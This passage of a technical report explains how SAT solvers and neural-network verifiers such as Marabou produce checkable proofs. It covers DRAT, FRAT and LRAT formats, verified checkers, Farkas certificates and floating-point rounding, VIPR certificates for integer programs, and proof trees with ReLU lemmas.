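When a solver learns a clause, it can usually identify exactly which clauses led to it, but a DRAT proof omits this information. Baek and colleagues designed FRAT so that the solver can include it as hints where this is easy and leave the hints out elsewhere. The solver also lists the clauses still present at the end, so the elaborator can start working backwards immediately.

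| Format | Content of a line that adds a clause | Program that finds the clauses for unit propagation |
|---|---|---|
| DRAT | The clause | The checker or the elaborator |
| FRAT | Identifier, clause and optional hints | The solver where it gives hints, otherwise the elaborator |
| LRAT | Identifier, clause and hints | The solver or the elaborator, before checking starts |

CaDiCaL, a leading solver, has more than 30 places in its code that add clauses. Baek and colleagues wrote hints for about a third of them, though covering only the three or four most frequent ones cut elaboration time by over 70%. On 96 unsatisfiable formulas from a 2019 competition, the modified solver was about 6% slower than the original, but the median elaboration time fell by 84% and the median peak memory use by more than 94%. Without the hints, the speed advantage disappeared. The memory savings remained, because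 they come from reading the proof from disk in two passes instead of loading all of it into memory.

### Verified checkers and their speed

An LRAT checker is simple enough that researchers can prove its code correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two, one in Coq and one in ACL2, which are systems for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks. For each, they proved that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula has no solution.

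The program that runs can still contain errors that such a theorem does not cover. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) lists three sources: the tool that turns the verified algorithm into ordinary source code, the code that reads the files, and the compiler. The paper's checker, cake_lpr, is written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The checker's correctness theorem covers the machine code and the reading of the input file.

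Tan and colleagues compared four verified checkers on 102 formulas from the 2019 competition that CaDiCaL had shown to be unsatisfiable. Every program had a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. GRATchk, which its developer verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, uses GRAT, a format with hints similar to LRAT's.

| Checker | Proofs accepted | Reason for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GRATchk | 100 | The elaborator aborted on 2 |
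| cake_lpr | 97 | The elaborator ran out of time on 5 |
| ACL2 checker | 96 | The elaborator ran out of time on 5, and the checker could not read 1 |
| Coq checker | 36 | The elaborator ran out of time on 5, and the checker on 61 |

Every failure with GRATchk and cake_lpr occurred during elaboration, the search for hints, rather than in the verified checker. Solving, elaborating and checking together took on average 3.5 times as long with cake_lpr as with GRATchk, partly because the GRAT elaborator ran on eight threads.

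A verified checker is slower than an ordinary one, but the difference can be small compared with the time needed to solve the formula. One test used formulas about covering a chessboard with dominoes after removing two opposite corners, which is impossible. For a 100-by-100 board, the solver needed 3,599 seconds and produced a proof with about 9.5 million steps. An unverified checker written in C took 9.3 seconds to check the proof, and the verified checker cake_lpr took 44.2 seconds.

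The type of step a format allows can affect the total time more than the checker does. In addition to LRAT, cake_lpr accepts propagation redundancy steps, which generalise RAT. When a RAT step adds a clause, any solution that the clause would exclude can be turned into one it allows by changing one variable. A propagation redundancy step can change several variables, and it lists the changes. For the largest formula in the test about placing pigeons in too few holes, solving, elaborating and checking took 225 seconds with these steps. When Tan and colleagues first translated the proof into RAT steps, the total was 6,166 seconds.

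Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes an LRAT checker that processes a proof while the solver is still writing it. The checker is verified down to its code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code.

### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

The best-known large SAT proof settled whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5). Heule and colleagues showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

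The formula has one variable for each number, which determines the part the number belongs to. Each triple adds two clauses, one that prevents all three numbers from being in the first part and one that does the same for the second. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Since the two parts are interchangeable, Heule and colleagues also chose in advance which part contains 2,520. This step removes half of the possible solutions, but a RAT proof can justify it.

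They divided the formula into a million cases, each of which fixed the values of some variables, and split these again into billions of smaller ones. The search took about 35,000 CPU hours, or about two days on 800 processor cores. The full proof has three components:

- The transformation proof justifies the simplifications.
- The case proofs show that each of the million cases has no solution.
- The tautology proof shows that the cases cover every possibility.

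A clause learned within a case is valid only in that case. To combine the case proofs into one, the solver has to add the negation of the case to each such clause.

The case proofs took up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues therefore published only a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, from which anyone can regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 CPU hours and check them in about 16,000 more.

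*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check by a formally verified program that read GRIT, an earlier proof format with hints. The paper puts the regenerated proofs at 175 terabytes without hints and 389 with them. Solving the cases again took 508 CPU days, adding the hints took 871, and running the verified checker took 2,608. The checker also confirmed, in 12 minutes, that the cases cover every possibility.

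GRIT does not support RAT steps, so this check left out the transformation proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues were able to check it with LRAT, a format that includes RAT steps. Their Coq checker verified the transformation proof in 8 minutes and 25 seconds, and the ACL2 checker verified its 68,667 added clauses in less than 9 seconds.

Even then, the result depends on whether the formula expresses the mathematical question correctly. The program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by reading it. According to Tan and colleagues, other researchers later proved the translation correct in Coq.

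### The rules of the SAT Competition

The SAT Competition, which compares solvers on several hundred formulas, made it normal for solvers to output proofs. Its 2013 edition had separate tracks that required proofs. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) reduced the permitted formats to one, DRAT. Some runs that year produced proofs of over 100 gigabytes, which was the storage limit, so the organisers later also accepted a more compact binary version of DRAT. In 2023 they let entrants choose between several checkers for the first time.

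In the 2026 SAT Competition, every solver in the Main track, which is for single-core programs, has to write a proof for each "no solution" answer. The entrant chooses one of three checkers, and the competition's *Output Format* lists a formally verified checking pipeline for each. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, the organisers disqualify a solver if it gives a wrong answer or if its chosen checker finds a proof incorrect. VNN-COMP only deducts points for a false "holds".

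Large proofs still cause practical problems. In 2025, the SAT Competition moved from machines with 128 gigabytes of memory to machines with about 30, and several runs crashed, some of them while checking large proofs. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest proofs at recent competitions are starting to reach a terabyte.

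The 2026 rules do not require proofs from solvers that run on many cores. One group entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checks proofs while it runs. KIT (2026) reports that this version performed significantly worse than the group's other entry but gives extremely high confidence in its results. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from checking, because the two versions also used different underlying solvers.

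### From clauses to ReLU networks

The tree of cases carries over directly to network verification. In the toy network from the start of the report, let p mean that the first ReLU is active and q that the second one is. The verifier found three cases without a counterexample, and each gives a clause:

1. p, because the first ReLU cannot be inactive
2. not p or q, because the second ReLU cannot be inactive if the first is active
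3. not p or not q, because the two ReLUs cannot both be active

A single LRAT line, "4 0 1 2 3 0", completes the proof. Clause 1 makes p true, clause 2 makes q true, and clause 3 is then false. The proof serves the same purpose as the tautology proof for the Pythagorean triples, since it shows that the three cases cover every combination of phases. Some network verifiers also learn clauses of this kind during the search and use them to skip cases.

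RUP steps remain valid in this setting, but RAT steps may not. RAT steps rely on being able to change a variable's value as long as the clauses stay true. But the value of p also depends on the network's inputs, and the clauses don't encode this dependence. If no clause contained "not p", the RAT condition would allow a proof to add "p", even if every counterexample had the first ReLU inactive.

Clauses also cannot express why the three clauses above are true, because they contain only true-or-false variables. The third, for example, depends on a bound on b2 that comes from the real-valued inputs x1 and x2.

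Arithmetic is awkward to express in clause proofs, even when the values are only true or false. The solver CryptoMiniSat can reason about whether an odd or even number of variables is true by solving linear equations. Baek and colleagues write that entrants in SAT competitions switch this method off, because producing a DRAT proof of its steps is too difficult or takes as much time as the method saves.

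Proof formats for problems with numbers therefore add other kinds of steps, as Alethe does for SMT solvers. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists a separate verified checker, cake_vipr, for results from mixed-integer linear programming. A proof about a network needs an arithmetic argument, for every case at the end of the tree, that no real numbers satisfy that case's linear equations and bounds.

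## Farkas certificates for linear constraints and the effect of rounding

After enough case splits, each remaining case of a query consists of linear equations and bounds that contradict each other. A Farkas vector proves the contradiction, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever linear constraints have no solution.

### The lemma and its easy half

The constraints can be written as A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, where V is the vector of the n variables, l and u are the vectors of their lower and upper bounds, and A is the matrix of coefficients, with a row for each of the m equations and a column for each variable. An equation with a constant term fits this form if the constant is replaced by an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds both equal it.

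Isac and colleagues state the lemma for this form. Exactly one of these is true:

- Some V within the bounds satisfies A·V = 0.
- There is a list w of m multipliers for which w·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds.

The expression w·A·V is a weighted sum. It multiplies the left-hand side of each equation by that equation's multiplier and adds up the results.

The two statements cannot both be true. If V is a solution, the left-hand side of every equation is 0, so the weighted sum is 0. But V also lies within the bounds, so the second statement makes the same sum negative. A checker relies only on this half of the lemma. The other half, that a suitable w exists whenever there is no solution, matters for the verifier because it guarantees that every contradictory case has such a certificate.

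The condition on w covers infinitely many values of V, but one calculation is enough to check it. The weighted sum is linear, so it is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound.

The toy query with both ReLUs active has five equations, and the vector for this case is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0):

| Equation | Meaning | Multiplier |
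|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | Input of the first ReLU | −2 |
| −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | Input of the second ReLU | 1 |
| f2 − y = 0 | Output | 0 |
| b1 − f1 = 0 | First ReLU is active | −2 |
| b2 − f2 = 0 | Second ReLU is active | 0 |

In the weighted sum, b1 and f1 cancel, which leaves −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. The bounds x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b2 ≥ 0 imply that the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It cannot be 0, so this case contains no counterexample.

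### Multipliers and duality

Multipliers can also prove a bound on a quantity. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) gives the example of minimising 2x + y subject to 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1, so the minimum is at least 1. The point x = 3/7, y = 1/7 satisfies both constraints and reaches this value, so the minimum is exactly 1.

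Every linear program has a dual, the problem of finding the multipliers that prove the best bound. By strong duality, this bound equals the optimum if an optimum exists.

Farkas's lemma follows from the same theory. Consider the linear program that maximises the constant 0 over all solutions of A·V = 0 within the bounds on V. For any vector w, the largest value of w·A·V within those bounds is an upper bound on this maximum, because w·A·V is 0 at every solution. If a solution exists, the maximum is 0, so no w gives a negative bound. If some w gives the bound −2, then 2w gives −4, and larger multiples lower the bound without limit. By duality, this happens exactly when the constraints have no solution. Any w that gives a negative bound is a Farkas vector.

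### Reading the vector from the simplex method

The simplex method looks for a solution, but it also produces the multipliers when it fails. Its row operations add multiples of equations to other equations. For the toy query, three lines lead to the contradiction:

1. Start with the second equation: −b2 − 2·f1 = 0.
2. Subtract twice the fourth equation: −b2 − 2·b1 = 0.
3. Subtract twice the first equation: −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0.

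The multipliers are therefore 1 for the second equation and −2 for both the fourth and the first.

A real run may rewrite the table many thousands of times, so replaying its history would be slow. Isac and colleagues avoid this by giving each equation its own marker variable with both bounds equal to 0. For the toy query, with markers a1 to a5, the first equation becomes x1 − x2 − b1 + a1 = 0. The same three steps now end with

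−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1 + a2 − 2·a4 = 0.

The coefficients of a1 to a5 are −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, and together they form the Farkas vector. This works after any sequence of row operations, because each operation applies to the marker columns in the same way as to all the others. To get the vector, the verifier only has to copy the last m entries of a row.

In the toy query, the simplex method stops because b2 is stuck below its lower bound. The markers in b2's row then give the vector directly. If a variable is stuck above its upper bound instead, the verifier reverses all the signs.

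### One vector for each tightened bound

Verifiers also tighten bounds during the search, and a contradiction often depends on a tightened bound instead of an original one. Storing a separate proof for each tightening would use too much memory, since a run can contain many thousands of tightenings, most of them irrelevant to the final contradiction.

Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector expresses the bound in terms of the original bounds only. At the start, every vector contains only zeros. For the toy query with both ReLUs active, the updates are:

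- The first equation and the bounds on x1 and x2 give b1 ≥ 1. Its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
- The fourth equation gives f1 ≥ 1, because b1 ≥ 1. Its vector is the one for b1 plus the one for the fourth equation, (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
- The second equation gives b2 ≤ −2, because f1 ≥ 1. Its vector is −2 times the one for f1 plus the one for the second equation, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

In general, when an equation gives a new bound on a variable, the verifier computes that bound's vector from the vectors of the bounds it used. It multiplies each of these vectors by the coefficient of the corresponding variable in the equation, then adds the results to the equation's own vector.

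The verifier can then discard intermediate bounds such as b1 ≥ 1. The vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) combines the equations into x1 − x2 − f1 = 0, so f1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 1 follows from the bounds on x1 and x2 alone.

A contradiction occurs when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The Farkas vector is then the upper bound's vector minus the lower bound's vector. In the toy query, the lower bound b2 ≥ 0 comes from the case split and still has the zero vector, so the Farkas vector is again (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). When the first ReLU is inactive, the split gives b1 ≤ 0 and the first equation gives b1 ≥ 1. The table has three equations in this case, so the Farkas vector is (0, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 0). It combines the equations into −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, whose left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.

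For n variables and m equations, the verifier stores 2n vectors with m entries each, so storage is proportional to n·m regardless of the number of tightenings. An ACAS Xu network needs about 610 variables (5 inputs, 5 outputs, and an input and an output for each of the 300 ReLUs) and 305 equations before any split. The vectors then contain about 370,000 numbers, or 3 megabytes in double precision.

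A case split adds new bounds, which count as original bounds and start with zero vectors. Older vectors remain valid, because a split only narrows the variables' ranges. For example, suppose a vector uses z = x − y to prove z ≤ 3 from x ≤ 4 and y ≥ 1. If a split then gives x ≤ 2, the same vector proves z ≤ 1. Some tightenings use the ReLU itself instead of a linear equation, so no vector can express them, and the verifier stores them as lemmas in the proof tree.

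### Why an inexact vector can still be a proof

Marabou computes its vectors in floating-point arithmetic, so every update can introduce a small error. Suppose the fourth entry of the toy vector comes out as −1.99 instead of −2. Then b1 and f1 no longer cancel, and the weighted sum becomes

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 + 0.01·b1 − 0.01·f1 = 0.

The toy query's bounds include b1 ≤ 0.5 and f1 ≥ 0, so the two extra terms add at most 0.005, and the left-hand side is at most −1.995. The paper assumes b1 ≤ 0.5, but its assumed bounds conflict with the network. The allowed inputs do imply b1 ≤ 4, which gives a maximum of −1.96. With either bound, the left-hand side can't be 0, so the inexact vector is a complete proof.

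The proof of the easy half of Farkas' lemma does not depend on how the verifier found w or on whether any terms cancel. If the exact maximum of the weighted sum is negative, the constraints have no solution, even if the verifier guessed w.

In general, the inexact vector is valid whenever the margin exceeds the residual. The margin is how far the ideal vector's maximum lies below 0, and the residual is the most that the errors can add to the sum within the bounds. In the example, the margin is 2 and the residual is 0.005. Multiplying the vector by a positive constant changes both in the same proportion, so only their ratio matters.

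The rule fails in three situations:

- A variable has no bound in the direction that matters. If b1 had no upper bound, the term 0.01·b1 could grow without limit, and the vector would prove nothing.
- The bounds are finite but very wide. With b1 ≤ 200, the extra term could reach 2 and use up the whole margin. Ranges can grow quickly in deep networks. A chain of 50 neurons that each double their input turns the range 0 to 1 into 0 to 2^50, about 10^15. An error of 10^−15 in the coefficient of the last neuron can then add about 1 to the sum.
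- The margin is tiny because the constraints almost have a solution. The darkened images that Jia and Rinard used against MIPVerify lead to such queries, since the property only just holds for them.

If every variable has finite bounds, an exact Farkas vector stays valid when rounded to enough digits, because a small enough error can't eliminate the margin by which the vector proves infeasibility. Double precision may not provide enough digits. Without finite bounds, some terms must cancel exactly, so rounding may invalidate the vector no matter how many digits are kept.

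In all three situations, a checker that computes the maximum exactly rejects the vector. The user is left without a proof, but no false proof is accepted. Such failures seem to be rare in practice. In Marabou's first experiments, only 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed the check.

### Floating point, intervals and fractions

This assumes that the checker evaluates the weighted sum exactly. A checker that uses floating-point arithmetic can repeat the verifier's mistakes. In the network that Zombori and colleagues used to fool MIPVerify, the input of one ReLU is c = ω·B − ω + 1, with ω = 2^54. Suppose a case allows B between 0 and 1 and requires c ≥ 0.5. The case has a solution, B = 1 and c = 1, so no vector can prove it contradictory. A candidate vector that selects only the equation for c gives a maximum of ω − ω + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is not negative.

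The result depends on the arithmetic. Suppose the checker adds the terms in the order 1 − ω + ω − 0.5:

| Arithmetic | After 1 − ω | After adding ω | Final result | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | −ω | 0 | −0.5 | Accepts a false proof |
| Double precision, always rounding up | −ω + 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Rejects |
| Exact fractions | −ω + 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Rejects |

Floating-point evaluation takes the least computation, about one multiplication and one addition for each nonzero coefficient. It almost certainly gives the right answer when the margin is large and the numbers are moderate in size, but the result is not a proof unless the checker also bounds its own rounding error.

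Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding error by replacing each number with a range that contains the true value. After every operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so most operations have to be done at least twice. If the upper end of the final range is negative, the proof is valid. An interval checker never accepts an invalid proof, as long as its code and the computer's rounding modes work correctly, but it can reject a valid one if the margin is smaller than the width of the final range.

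A checker that uses exact arithmetic makes no rounding errors, so it accepts every valid vector and rejects every invalid one. It can use the verifier's floating-point output directly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. If the verifier outputs −1.99 where the intended value is −2, the checker doesn't need to recover the −2.

Exact arithmetic needs longer numbers. The product of two double-precision numbers can need 106 binary digits instead of 53, and a sum can need many more if its terms differ greatly in size. This growth stays limited in a checker, which only multiplies and adds. An exact simplex solver also divides, and its numerators and denominators can grow with every step.

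### Safe bounds from approximate solutions

Correcting for a residual is older than neural network verification. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, used it to make ordinary optimisation software reliable. In their method, a fast solver finds approximate multipliers, and interval arithmetic is used to compute the residual left where they fail to cancel exactly. The method then uses the variables' bounds to calculate the largest error this residual could cause, and subtracts it.

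In the example by Cheung and colleagues, suppose the solver returns the multipliers 1 and −0.99 instead of 1 and −1. The constraints then combine into 2.03x + 0.98y ≥ 1.01. The quantity of interest, 2x + y, differs from the left-hand side by −0.03x + 0.02y, so it is at least 1.01 − 0.03x + 0.02y. The quality of the resulting bound depends on the ranges of x and y:

| Range of x and y | Proven lower bound on 2x + y |
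|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| 0 to 100 | −1.99 |

The true minimum is 1, so all three bounds are correct, but the last one is useless. The guarantee in the preprint *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* that no solution is lost therefore covers only problems whose variables all have rigorous bounds "of reasonable size". The preprint also notes that ordinary solvers can return wrong solutions even when all the coefficients and the solution are small integers.

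The correction takes little computation. When all variables have finite bounds, a closely related bound by Jansson coincides with the bound of Neumaier and Shcherbina, and Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* estimates that computing it takes about n² operations. This is comparable to a few simplex steps on a full tableau.

Jansson's theorem also covers variables without bounds, under stricter conditions. If a variable has no upper bound, its leftover coefficient must have a sign for which the missing bound isn't needed. If it has no bounds at all, the coefficient must be exactly 0. Keil and Jansson (2006) tested rigorous bounds on a standard collection of linear programs and found that computing them takes more work as a problem gets closer to having no solution.

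Another remedy is to repair the multipliers. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a method that adjusts an approximate dual solution to satisfy every constraint exactly. The method reuses parts of the calculation throughout a branch-and-bound search and is faster than solving a sequence of linear programs exactly.

The simpler correction suits neural network queries because their allowed inputs normally form a bounded set. Bound propagation can then compute finite bounds for every neuron. These bounds may be unreasonably large, depending on the network's depth and weights.

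### Certificates for integer programs

Exact solvers avoid false results from rounding by calculating with fractions. Using only fractions tends to be very slow, so *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* combines fast floating-point calculations with exact ones. An exact solver can still contain programming errors, so *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) recommends a certificate for each solved problem.

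The standard certificate format for mixed integer linear programs is VIPR, which Cheung and colleagues introduced. A VIPR file contains the problem and a list of further constraints, each with a reason why it follows. The checker reads the list from top to bottom and never has to reconstruct the search tree. The format allows these kinds of reasons:

- The constraint is a weighted sum of earlier ones.
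- The constraint comes from rounding an earlier one. If x2 is a whole number and x2 ≥ 1/4, then x2 ≥ 1.
- The constraint is an assumption that opens a branch.
- The constraint holds in both branches of a split, so it no longer depends on either assumption. Cheung and colleagues call this unsplitting.

Their example has two whole-number variables and three constraints: C1 is 2·x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 1, C2 is 3·x1 − 4·x2 ≤ 2, and C3 is −x1 + 6·x2 ≤ 3. Fractions such as x1 = 10/17, x2 = −1/17 satisfy all three, but no whole numbers do. The certificate proves this by deriving the impossible constraint 0 ≥ 1:

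| Label | Constraint | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 ≤ 0 | Assumption | A1 |
| A2 | x1 ≥ 1 | Assumption | A2 |
| A3 | x2 ≤ 0 | Assumption | A3 |
| C4 | 0 ≥ 1 | C1 − 2·A1 − 3·A3 | A1, A3 |
| A4 | x2 ≥ 1 | Assumption | A4 |
| C5 | 0 ≥ 1 | −1/3·C3 − 1/3·A1 + 2·A4 | A1, A4 |
| C6 | x2 ≥ 1/4 | −1/4·C2 + 3/4·A2 | A2 |
| C7 | x2 ≥ 1 | Rounding C6 up | A2 |
| C8 | 0 ≥ 1 | −1/3·C2 − C3 + 14/3·C7 | A2 |
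| C9 | 0 ≥ 1 | Unsplitting C4 and C5 on A3 and A4 | A1 |
| C10 | 0 ≥ 1 | Unsplitting C8 and C9 on A1 and A2 | None |

The multipliers in C4, C5 and C8 are Farkas vectors for the three branches of the search. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so constraints with "≤" get negative multipliers and those with "≥" get positive ones.

To save space, a VIPR file omits the last column, which the checker computes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) treats this omission as a possible ambiguity and removes the ambiguity in its own version of the format. The paper also proves that a valid certificate guarantees the claimed result, either infeasibility or a range for the optimum.

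Cheung and colleagues added certificates to an exact version of the solver SCIP and wrote a checker that uses exact fractions. They tested both on 107 problems, with limits of one hour and 10 gigabytes for each certificate. The averages for the problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates were:

| | Easy set | Numerically difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved both ways | 39 of 57 | 13 of 50 |
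| Solving without a certificate | 23.2 s | 22.9 s |
| Solving with a certificate | 48.0 s | 40.7 s |
| Removing unnecessary steps | 3.6 s | 2.2 s |
| Checking | 11.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Size before and after removing steps | 77 MB, 34 MB | 49 MB, 15 MB |

Checking certificates took much less time than solving, even in exact arithmetic. Solving took about twice as long with certificates, but writing the file accounted for only about 7% of the time on the easy problems. Much of the remaining slowdown came from switching off the faster ways of computing bounds, which could not yet produce certificates. On 17 problems, the certificate reached the size limit before the solver finished. Removing unnecessary steps from the certificates helped most in such cases, shrinking one from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes.

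Long fractions remain a problem for exact solvers. In *Safe/Verifiable GMI cuts*, Eifler and Gleixner found that adding one kind of derived constraint drastically slowed down a few exact linear programs. They therefore rounded the coefficients to fractions with denominators of at most 2^17. To keep each constraint valid, they adjusted its right-hand side using the rounding differences multiplied by the variables' bounds, the same correction that makes an inexact Farkas vector safe.

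VIPR could also certify the answers of MILP-based verifiers like MIPVerify. For a ReLU with input s between l and u and output z, the MILP contains a binary variable δ and four constraints: z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·δ and z ≤ s − l·(1 − δ). The constraints force z = 0 and s ≤ 0 when δ = 0, and z = s and s ≥ 0 when δ = 1. Branching on δ therefore splits on the ReLU's phase.

The MILP matches the network only if l and u are valid bounds, and the certificate does not show that they are. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that VIPR checks a proof only against the problem written in the same file, which may differ from the intended one because of implementation errors. For example, if the file includes the toy query's assumed bound b1 ≤ 0.5, the first equation alone gives a contradiction, since x1 − x2 is at least 1. A checker would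 correctly accept this proof for any condition on the output, including 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. The network's output is always 0, which meets that condition, so the resulting "holds" verdict would be false.

### Proposals for rational certificates

Two papers from December 2025 propose exact fractions as the standard for certificates about ReLU networks. In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) writes all constraints as inequalities A·v ≤ b, with two inequalities for each equation. A Farkas certificate is then a list of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality. Scaling the inequalities by these multipliers and adding them gives exactly 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, which is impossible.

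The paper also defines entailment certificates, which prove that one inequality follows from others. A verifier can use them to justify a tightened bound. By duality, every linear inequality that holds on a nonempty set of solutions has a certificate with rational multipliers. In one example, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, z1 = ReLU(x1 − 3/4) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 3/4), and the property to prove is z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. A straight line above each ReLU's graph gives z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4. Adding these two inequalities to a quarter of x1 ≤ 1 and a quarter of x2 ≤ 1 gives the property.

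A Farkas certificate in this format cannot prove the property, because the violation is the strict inequality z1 + z2 > 1/2 and the format allows only "≤" and "≥". The non-strict version, z1 + z2 ≥ 1/2, has a solution at x1 = x2 = 1, so it cannot be refuted. Gokavarapu's Farkas certificate instead refutes z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12, which is a weaker result. The entailment certificate proves the original claim.

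Another theorem limits the size of certificates. If the constraints have d variables, some Farkas certificate uses at most d + 1 constraints, however many the verifier has generated. The toy query with both ReLUs active has 7 variables, so 8 constraints are enough, and its certificate needs only 6: three equations and the bounds on x1, x2 and b2. Because d counts neurons as well as inputs, the limit can still be large for a real network.

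The format is stricter than that of Isac and colleagues. Its checker rejects a certificate unless the left-hand sides cancel exactly, so it would reject the toy vector with −1.99 even though the margin is ample. A verifier can fix this by adding 0.01 times each of the bounds b1 ≤ 0.5 and f1 ≥ 0, which cancels the leftover terms. The checker of Isac and colleagues chooses the multipliers for the bounds itself, so it makes this fix automatically.

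*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) outlines a verifier that would produce such certificates at every step. Checking one takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The paper also proposes merging results from the two halves of a region. For example, if an output is at most 0 in one half and at most 1 in the other, it is at most 1 in the whole region. The paper suggests reusing such bounds globally, but this is valid only if the region is the entire set of allowed inputs.

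Neither paper includes experiments. The first works through small examples by hand. The second does the same for a network with two ReLUs, recommends benchmarks and measurements for a future evaluation, and releases no software. Their theorems rest on standard linear programming results, but the papers give no evidence of how long the fractions would become, or how much time exact checking would take, for a network of realistic size.

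## Proof trees from simplex-based verifiers

A Farkas vector refutes a single case in which every constraint is linear. To certify a "holds" answer, a verifier has to refute every case it reached and show that these cases cover the whole query. In 2022, Isac and colleagues obtained the refutations and the evidence of coverage from the search of Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with its own simplex solver. They knew of no earlier verifier that could produce such a proof.

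Marabou builds the proof as a tree while it searches. The root represents the whole query. Each case split becomes an inner node with one child for each phase of the ReLU, and each infeasible subquery becomes a leaf with a Farkas vector. When Marabou uses a ReLU to tighten a bound, it attaches a lemma to the current node and records the rule it applied.

### Three leaves for the toy query

In the example by Isac and colleagues, the verifier splits on the first ReLU of the toy network and then, in the active case, on the second. This gives three leaves:

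| Case | Constraints from the splits | Content of the leaf | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 = 0 | (−1, 0, 0) | −x1 + x2 + b1 should be 0 but is at most −1 |
| First active, second inactive | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0, b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0 | The variable f2 | f2 is 0 but must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0, f2 = b2, b2 ≥ 0 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 should be 0 but is at most −2 |

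Each active phase adds an equation, so the vector has five entries in the last leaf and three in the first. The middle leaf needs no multipliers because the split sets f2 to a value that violates the query. That leaf records only the variable whose bounds conflict.

If the verifier starts by splitting on the second ReLU, it can prove the same answer with a tree of only two leaves. The inactive case fails because of f2, as before. In the active case, f2 = b2 = −2·f1, which cannot be positive because f1 is never negative. The vector (0, 1, 0, 1) refutes this case without a split on the first ReLU. So the size of a proof depends on the verifier's choices as well as the query.

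### Lemmas for bounds that depend on a ReLU

Suppose f = ReLU(b), both variables are at most 7, and Marabou then derives f ≤ 5. Since b never exceeds f, b is also at most 5. Unless some equation links f to b, no Farkas vector can prove this, so Marabou stores it as a lemma. The 2022 version supports five rules:

1. If f ≥ c and c is positive, then b ≥ c.
2. If b ≥ c and c is positive, then f ≥ c.
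3. If f ≤ c, then b ≤ c.
4. If b ≤ c and c is zero or negative, then f ≤ 0.
5. If b ≤ c and c is positive, then f ≤ c.

Each lemma consists of the new bound, the rule Marabou used to derive it, and a Farkas vector that proves the bound to which Marabou applied the rule. The checker has the same list of rules and accepts no others.

Lemmas can settle the toy query without a split:

1. The vector (1, 0, 0) selects the equation b1 = x1 − x2, which proves b1 ≥ 1. By rule 2, f1 ≥ 1.
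2. The vector (0, 1, 0) selects the equation b2 = −2·f1. Since f1 ≥ 1, this proves b2 ≤ −2. By rule 4, f2 ≤ 0.
3. The vector (0, 0, 1) selects the equation f2 − y = 0. Since f2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.25, the left-hand side is at most −0.25, which is a contradiction.

The proof is a single node with two lemmas and one Farkas vector. The second lemma uses the bound f1 ≥ 1 from the first, because Marabou treats a lemma's bound as an original bound once it has derived it. A lemma's bound applies in the lemma's node and all nodes below it, but it may be false elsewhere in the tree because its justification can depend on the splits above that node.

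Lemmas take more memory than linear tightenings. Marabou overwrites a variable's vector whenever it finds a better linear bound, but it has to keep a lemma as long as a later vector might depend on it. In 2025, Isac and colleagues introduced a method that finds and deletes the lemmas a proof does not use.

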